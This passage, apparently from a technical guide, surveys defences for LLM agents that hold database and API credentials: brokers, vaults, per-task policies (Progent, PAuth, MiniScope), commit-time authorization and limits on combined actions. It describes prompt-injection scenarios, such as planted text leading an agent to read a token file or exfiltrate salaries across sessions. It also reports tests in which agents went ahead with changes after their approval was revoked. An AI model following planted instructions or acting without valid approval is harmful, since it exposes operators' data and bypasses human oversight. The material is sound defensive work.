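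The last drawback is that a program needs an initial secret to obtain short-lived credentials. Vault will not issue a database password until the program has a Vault token, so the program needs some way to prove its identity. If the developer puts a long-lived Vault token in the agent's settings file, a thief can use it to request new database credentials for as long as the token is valid. Google Cloud's instructions have a similar weakness because they let a program identify itself with a service account key, which can also be a long-lived file.

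The platform that runs the program can solve most of this. Kubernetes writes a signed token into a file inside the pod. The token lasts an hour by default and names the service that should accept it. Vault can check this token and issue its own in return, so the developer doesn't have to store a starting secret. A developer's laptop has no such platform, so the developer usually has to log in through a browser.

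Even the platform's token sits in a file that the agent process can read. If the agent has a tool for running shell commands, text planted by an attacker could lead it to read the file, log in to Vault and request any database credential that the pod's identity allows.

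## Keeping credentials outside the agent and checking each call

Even a short-lived token sits somewhere the agent process can read it. A credential broker avoids this because it is a separate service that holds credentials and uses them on the agent's behalf. The agent can request a query, but it never logs in to the database. Because every request passes through the broker, the company can also check each one before it runs.

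### One query through a broker

Suppose Maya, the support worker from the earlier example, asks why order 4417 is late. With a broker in place, the query runs like this:

1. The model writes a tool call that names a connection and an operation, and the agent process sends it to the broker along with a session token that the broker issued for Maya's task.

```
{ "connection": "support-db", "operation": "read",
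  "table": "orders", "columns": ["status", "carrier"],
  "where": { "id": 4417 } }
```

2. A rule in the broker allows or refuses the call. Text in the model's context can't change this rule.
3. The broker builds a parameterized SQL query and runs it over its own database connection as `delivery_agent`.
4. The broker returns the rows, without a password or connection string.

With a web API, the broker can add the key to each request it forwards. PostgreSQL checks a password only at login, so a database broker has to open and hold the connection itself. It can then pick a role for each task and close the connection when the task ends.

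The session token is also a credential, and a thief could use it until the session ends. But it works only at the broker, and only for calls that the broker's rule allows.

The broker protects the database only if the agent can't connect any other way. If the old connection string is still in a settings file, an agent that can read files can bypass the broker. The operator therefore has to change the old password and configure the database to accept connections only from the broker's machine.

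### Sixteen probes of one broker

In September 2026, Kenney and colleagues, whose five stages of credential exposure appeared earlier, tested their own company's broker, Corvic Security Vault. An administrator registers each outside service as a connector, a record of the service's web address, the secret and the name of the header that carries it. Code that the agent runs receives only the connector's identifier. When that code sends a request to the registered address, the vault adds the secret outside the running process.

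The researchers ran two experiments in the vault's isolated Python environment. One used a connector for FRED, an economic data service, and the other a connector for GitHub. They wrote down the expected result of each probe before running it. The main ones were:

| Probe | Result |
|---|---|
| Call GitHub without supplying a credential | The call succeeded under an authenticated identity |
| Search the environment variables, the process's environment file and 12 common credential locations | No secret |
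| Inspect the request that the calling code had prepared | No credential in its headers |
| Send requests to three echo services, which return whatever they receive | No credential in the replies |
| Call OpenAI's API while the GitHub connector was attached | OpenAI refused the call because it had no credential |
| Request a cloud identity from the AWS and Google Cloud metadata addresses | Both requests timed out |

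All 16 probes gave the expected result. The GitHub call was the positive control, which showed that the vault was logging in. Without it, an environment with no network connection would have passed every test for leaks. The echo services and OpenAI's API were negative controls, which showed that the vault wasn't sending the GitHub token with every request.

The FRED connector put the key in a header, but FRED requires it as a parameter in the web address, so FRED rejected the request. The vault leaked nothing, and the researchers counted this as a functional failure, separate from the 16 security probes. Operators still have to test every connector, because a developer whose connector fails may be tempted to paste the key into the code.

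The experiments show that the basic design works in ordinary use, but they provide much less evidence about how it holds up against a determined attacker. The researchers didn't test redirects, the capture of refreshed OAuth tokens, MCP sessions or browser tools, and their search could miss secrets in unfamiliar formats. They also chose the probes themselves and ran them in their own account on a product their company sells.

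### Why an over-privileged connector remains dangerous

Kenney and colleagues also scored eight threats with and without the vault. Each score is a likelihood rating multiplied by an impact rating, both from 1 to 5. The ratings are the researchers' judgments, so the scores are neither probabilities nor measurements.

| Threat | Without the vault | With the vault |
|---|---|---|
| Someone pastes a secret into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
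| The agent finds a credential in its runtime | 20 | 4 |
| A credential goes to the wrong service | 20 | 4 |
| A thief reuses a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Logs or error messages reveal a secret | 16 | 8 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| Over-privileged connector | 20 | 15 |
| Misconfigured connector | 9 | 6 |

On this scale, 20 can only be 4 × 5 and 15 can only be 3 × 5, so the vault probably lowered one of the over-privileged connector's ratings by only one step. The reduction is small because, if an administrator gives the vault a token that can delete every table, the vault attaches that token to the agent's requests. In the Supabase demonstration, a broker that held `service_role` would have kept the developer's key secret but still run both of the attacker's queries.

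The score for prompt injection looks too generous. Kenney and colleagues write that this threat is one of the two that change least, yet their score for it falls by more than half. A vault stops planted text from extracting the credential, but it doesn't stop harmful calls that the connector permits. The researchers recommend running a standard injection benchmark against a vault to measure the remaining risk, which would be more informative than the ratings.

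### MiniScope: a broker that also chooses permissions

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, combine a broker with an automatic choice of permissions. Their system is for assistants that work in a person's own accounts, such as Gmail, Slack and Dropbox. The agent starts with no permissions and submits a plan of the API methods it wants to call. MiniScope then looks for the smallest set of OAuth scopes that covers the plan:

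```
minimize    Σ cost(v) · x(v)
such that   each planned call has at least one chosen scope that allows it
```

Here x(v) is 1 if MiniScope chooses scope v and 0 if it doesn't, and cost(v) is the number of API methods that the scope allows. A solver is useful because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, for example, 24 of the 37 methods can be authorized by more than one scope.

The user approves any new scopes, and the agent receives a session token. MiniScope intercepts each call, checks it against the session's permissions, and replaces the token with the user's real credential before forwarding the call.

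The researchers also ran the solver on commercial connectors and found six that requested more access than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes covering 50 methods when 32 would have been enough. The extra methods included ones for changing and deleting email, although the connector was advertised as read-only.

The cost function is crude because it counts a method that deletes a mailbox the same as one that reads a label. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) adds that the MiniScope paper doesn't discuss whether the solver's answer is unique. A task might need either read access to every calendar or full access to a single calendar, and neither set of permissions contains the other. Which set counts as "least" depends on the chosen costs.

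MiniScope also doesn't restrict what the agent does within an approved scope. Once a user allows the agent to send email, planted text can change the recipient. Preventing that requires a rule that checks the call's arguments.

### What a rule can check at each call

Call-time authorization means deciding, outside the model, whether to allow each tool call. Surapani and colleagues propose deciding at the moment of the call because most of the relevant facts are available by then. The table shows how such a rule applies to two queries from Maya's morning. The first comes soon after her question, and the second is the sub-agent's query at 10:15, five minutes after she lost access to customer records.

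| Information | Allowed query | Refused query |
|---|---|---|
| SQL | `SELECT status, carrier FROM orders WHERE id = 4417` | `SELECT name, salary FROM salaries` |
| User | Maya, who may see customer orders | Maya, whose access ended at 10:10 |
| Task | Explain why order 4417 is late | The same |
| Tool | Read from `support-db` | The same |
| Arguments | One order, two columns | Every row of the salary table |
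| Origin of the arguments | The order number is in Maya's question | The table is not in her question, and the agent has since read a customer's text |

Any one of three facts is enough to refuse the second query: Maya has lost access, the table is unrelated to her request, and the query's origin is doubtful. The narrow role `delivery_agent` would also block the query, but it lets the agent read all of the customer's orders, while the rule can limit the agent to the one Maya asked about. The role still protects the data if someone makes a mistake in the rule.

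The origin of the data is the hardest item to establish. Zhou and Zhang describe ToolFence, a system that checks where sensitive argument values came from. This works for an order number that the program can trace to Maya's message, but it is much harder for a value the model composed after reading several documents.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) examined common agent frameworks and found that they let developers choose which tools an agent has but don't authorize individual calls by default. A developer who enables a refund tool for one customer's complaint may therefore have let the agent refund any amount to anyone.

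Fixed limits help only partly. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that caps an agent's payments at $500. If a user asks the agent to pay $100, the cap would still let it pay $499. To prevent this, a person or system has to write a rule for each task.

### Systems that write a rule for each task

In *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025), a language model writes the rules and an ordinary program enforces them. Each rule names a tool and the arguments it may take, such as reading `orders` where the ID is 4417. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. The model writes the initial rules from the user's request alone, before any outside text can influence them.

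An agent often learns during a task that it needs something else. The model can then propose a new policy P′ to replace the old policy P. A solver, a program that works through logical formulas, compares the sets of calls that the two policies allow:

```
A(P′) ⊆ A(P)    apply the new policy automatically
otherwise       ask for approval
```

If planted text causes the model to add a rule that allows sending email, the solver detects that the new policy is more permissive, and Progent requests approval. Without approval, policy updates can only narrow the agent's permissions.

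In PAuth, a system built by Sharma and colleagues, each service works out for itself which calls a task requires. Suppose a user asks the agent to pay a quarter of their Citibank balance from their Chase account. Chase's server uses a language model to turn the request into a short program, then derives from it that it should expect a payment of one quarter of the balance to the user's Citi account. Citi signs the balance it returns, so the agent can't alter it. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 but not $101.

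The table gives both systems' results. AgentDojo and ASB are benchmarks in which agents do tasks such as banking and email while exposed to text planted to misdirect them. Sharma and colleagues built AuthBench from AgentDojo and added 634 calls that depart from the user's task.

| System and test | Attacks | Legitimate tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Progent, AgentDojo, GPT-4o | Success fell from 39.9% to 1.0% | Completion stayed about the same |
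| Progent, ASB, GPT-4o | Success fell from 70.3% to 3.9% | Completion stayed about the same |
| Progent, AgentDojo, Claude Sonnet 4 | Success fell from 6.8% to 0.5% | Little or no loss |
| PAuth, fully specified tasks | Stopped all 634 off-task calls | 100 of 100 ran without asking the user |
| PAuth, original wording | Stopped all 634 off-task calls | 71 of 100 ran without asking the user |

To obtain the Progent figures, Shi and colleagues imitated a careless user by automatically approving every request for wider permissions. The solver's warnings therefore had no effect, and the protection came mostly from the model writing sensible policies. The first policy alone lowered attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5%, and a careful human reviewer lowered it to zero. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled the legitimate ones. GPT-4o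 is now an old model, and the Claude Sonnet 4 result suggests that the gain in percentage points is smaller for models that already resist injection.

PAuth's perfect score measures something different, because the off-task calls went directly to the checker, whether or not a model would have made them. A call also counted as "stopped" if PAuth asked the user about it, and the user could still approve it. The 29 tasks that needed a prompt to the user had vague or indirect wording, such as adding a colleague to "the necessary channels". Much support work is worded this way. Unlike "Why is order 4417 late?", a request to "deal with the new tickets" leaves the customers' messages to determine what the agent should read.

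CaMeL prevents untrusted text from changing an agent's plan. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that the agent first writes a program to complete the task, and ordinary security analysis can then check how data would move through it. Text planted in a ticket can affect the values the program handles but not its sequence of steps. However, the model has to write code to process results it hasn't seen. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the method to several cooperating agents, reports that CaMeL needed a full description of each tool's output to complete a reasonable share of tasks. This is fairly easy to provide for a database, which already records the name and type of every column. But Shi and colleagues point out that CaMeL also requires changes to the agent's internal design and makes the agent less useful, whereas Progent fits between an existing agent and its tools.

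In *AgenTRIM*, Betser, Bose and colleagues (2026) describe a system that examines an agent's code and records of past runs to work out its actual tool interface, since written descriptions can be misleading. During a task, the system offers the agent only the tools needed for the current step and validates its calls. The researchers report substantially fewer successful attacks on AgentDojo while task performance stayed high.

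These systems differ in how much they rely on a model to set permissions. In MiniScope's tests, commercial models chose the minimal set of OAuth scopes in only 70–83% of cases, and open models in 20–34%. Progent's results are compatible with this, since they show that a model that chooses slightly too much access can still block most attacks. But a policy that a model wrote and nobody reviewed can't provide a guarantee.

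### Checking again when the change becomes permanent

An agent may prepare an action minutes or hours before it takes effect. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes an agent that prepares a software release whose only approval is then revoked. The files haven't changed, so a check on their version passes and the release goes ahead. The paper also identifies 17 security advisories for three existing agent products, whose flaws have all been fixed. In 12 of the advisories, the approval didn't cover what the agent did, and in five it stayed valid after a change that should have cancelled it, such as a rewritten script.

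The remedy is commit-time authorization, which checks the approval in the same step that makes the change permanent. In the support database, the broker could pay an approved refund of $40 with one transaction:

```
BEGIN;
UPDATE approvals SET used_at = now()
  WHERE refund_id = 81 AND amount = 40
    AND revoked_at IS NULL AND used_at IS NULL;
-- roll back unless exactly one row changed
UPDATE refunds SET status = 'paid'
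  WHERE id = 81 AND amount = 40;
COMMIT;
```

If a manager revokes the approval before the first UPDATE, no row changes and the broker cancels the refund. If the manager revokes it after that, the revocation has to wait until the transaction ends. The agent can't use the same approval twice.

A single approval has to match every part of the change. Suppose a manager approves an edit to version 7 of a ticket, the ticket moves to version 8, and the manager approves the edit to that version but then withdraws the second approval. A program that checks separately for a live approval and a current version could combine the approval for version 7 with the current version number, 8, and accept a change that nobody currently approves. Santos-Grueiro's system, CommitGate, requires all the evidence to belong to one approval.

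When the approval and the change are in different systems, a single database transaction can't cover both. Instead, the approval service can issue an expiring, single-use reservation, which the payment service uses up as it makes the payment.

Santos-Grueiro tested whether agents would notice on their own that they had lost an approval, using a prompt that stated the authorization rule. When a timely notice told them that the approval had changed, GPT, Claude Fable and Claude Sonnet avoided nearly all unauthorized changes, while Qwen and Gemma avoided fewer. Without a notice, all five models mostly went ahead, even when they had a tool that would have shown the change. In a set of coding tasks, an ordinary publishing service accepted all 12 releases whose approval had been revoked, and a protected one accepted none. After 11 of the refusals, the agents continued the task by publishing to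 a test site they had approval to use.

The check covers only the facts listed in the policy and the changes that go through the protected service. It can't take back information the agent has already disclosed.

### Human approval and fatigue

All of these systems eventually refer some decisions to a person. Zhu and colleagues describe existing products in which the agent asks before every call, only before risky ones, once when the user connects an account, or never. Asking every time gives the user the most control, but people soon stop reading the requests. Sharma and colleagues describe users who turn on automatic approval because they can't keep up with low-level calls. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, cites a review of 290 misuse reports in which users often had to choose between unrestricted file access and constant requests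 for approval.

The number of requests depends on what the system asks about:

| System | What needed approval |
|---|---|
| MiniScope, simulated Gmail user | 18–60% of requests, depending on how cautious the user was |
| Progent, AgentDojo | 6% of policy updates |
| PAuth, AuthBench | No calls in fully specified tasks, some in 29 of the 100 original ones |

MiniScope's simulation covered three months and about 500 requests, so its users would have answered between one and three questions a day. That is tolerable for a personal assistant. At the same rates, a support agent that handles 300 tickets a day would generate between 54 and 180 questions, and whoever answered them would probably start clicking "yes" without reading them before the day was over.

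MiniScope reduces repeated approval requests by letting the user allow a permission once, for the session or always. Choosing "always" brings back the standing access MiniScope was meant to prevent, though only for one scope. Kenney and colleagues would instead require approval only for a short list of actions, including transfers, deletions, bulk exports and changes to permissions. This is better for the support company because staff can review a few refunds or deletions carefully while the broker applies its rule to the rest.

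An approval request also has to show what the agent will do. Zhou and Zhang describe a design called SUDP, in which the user approves a standardized description of one operation, and the service that holds the credentials carries out only the operation that matches it. This prevents an agent from showing the user a harmless summary and running something else.

### Allowed calls that combine into a leak

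Checking each call separately can allow every step of a theft, such as reading a confidential document and then emailing it. Surapani and colleagues set out seven requirements for agent authorization and find that existing mechanisms most clearly fail to meet the one for limits on aggregation.

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, proposes checking each call against the session's history. Let H be the types of action the agent has already taken, a the type it now proposes, and X a list of pairs that must not occur together. The broker refuses the call if it would complete a pair:

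```
refuse a  if  {x, y} ⊆ H ∪ {a}  for some pair {x, y} in X
```

The support company could make reading staff records and sending email a prohibited pair. After the agent reads the salary table, the broker would block every email it tries to send for the rest of the session. When an agent delegates work, the sub-agent inherits all the prohibited pairs and can't remove any.

To test the method without relying on the model to resist the attack, Muruaga inserted the attacker's call into the agent's run right after its first legitimate call. Data theft on AgentDojo fell from 75–100%, depending on the area, to zero in all four. Another check, which compares each action with the declared task, lowered destructive attacks from 38.6% to 4.0% and manipulation from 90.5% to 12.1%, but the agent's task completion rate also fell, by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in the other.

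The zero holds only if the list of pairs is complete and the broker decides on one call at a time, so that it can't approve both calls in a pair at once. Writing the list is hard because the agent needs some dangerous pairs to do its job. A support agent has to read orders and send messages to customers, so the company can't prohibit that combination. It has to ensure instead that the orders belong to the customer who receives the message, which the row policies tied to each ticket already do.

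Muruaga assumes that an attacker can't operate across sessions, but a database agent can store data that a later session reads. Planted text could lead the agent to copy salaries into an internal notes table. In a new session with an empty history, the agent could then read the notes and email them, and neither session would contain a prohibited pair. To prevent this, the company would need to keep a label attached to the copied data or stop the agent from writing where other tasks read.

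The broker also has to count the rows an agent reads across queries and sessions. Reading one customer's address is routine, but an agent that reads 200,000 addresses one at a time has copied the customer database, and a limit on rows per query doesn't prevent this.

Permissions that are dangerous in combination can also be split between agents. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes analyzing, before deployment, how the permissions of a company's agents might combine. The analysis can flag a pair of agents that together could read payroll data and publish web pages, even if neither could do both alone.

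### Secrets in one place, delays and refusals

Security staff may object, with reason, that a broker gathers every secret in one place. In 2024 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and applications, detected unauthorized access to secrets that customers had stored for their applications, and advised them to replace their credentials. The attacker who broke into Railway in October 2026 also reached secrets that customers had stored there.

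Companies without a broker now keep the same secrets in settings files and logs on many machines, where an agent that also reads text from strangers can read them. A broker holds more secrets than any one of those machines, but it doesn't need to run a language model or open customers' tickets. A company can also limit the damage from a break-in by having the broker request a short-lived database login for each task instead of storing a password, and by running separate brokers for testing and production. Restricting the broker's database roles, for example so that they can't read salaries, limits what an intruder could reach through them. For one developer with a test database, all this is more work than the data justifies.

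Delay is a weaker objection. The published checks add little to the seconds that a model takes to write a call:

| Check | Added time or cost |
|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, tasks across several applications | 4.91 seconds became 5.23 |
| Muruaga, one authorization decision | 0.24 milliseconds for 99% of calls, on an idle machine |
| Santos-Grueiro, commit-time check | 0.17–0.63 milliseconds more than a simpler authorizer |
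| Sharma and colleagues, rules for one task | $0.002–$0.038 in model use for each service |

Asking a model to decide on permissions is much slower than using a solver. When Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5 choose the scopes instead, the same tasks took 20.5 seconds.

Besides causing delay, false refusals led to lost tasks in Muruaga's tests and extra prompts in PAuth's. Progent returns the reason for a refusal to the model, which can then try a permitted way to finish. An agent under an attacker's influence can also use these reasons to search for a call that works, so the broker should record repeated refusals and alert someone.

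The main drawback is probably the work of writing the rules. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) warns that policies have to be comprehensive and that a mistake can open a security hole or break a legitimate function. Rashidi surveyed 39 papers on the security of coding agents and found that none of the enforcement mechanisms deals with mistakes in the policy itself. The survey also cites a test of 1,709 lists of prohibited commands from GitHub, of which 69.0% to 98.6% were fragile, depending on the kind of bypass. An operator should therefore list what the agent may do and block everything else.

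The length of that list depends on the tools. For a support bot with `recent_orders` and a tool for replying to the current ticket, a developer can write the rules in an afternoon and test each one. For an analyst's agent that writes its own SQL, nobody can list the permitted queries in advance, so the broker can enforce only broad limits on tables, rows and recipients, and the database role's permissions must provide most of the protection.
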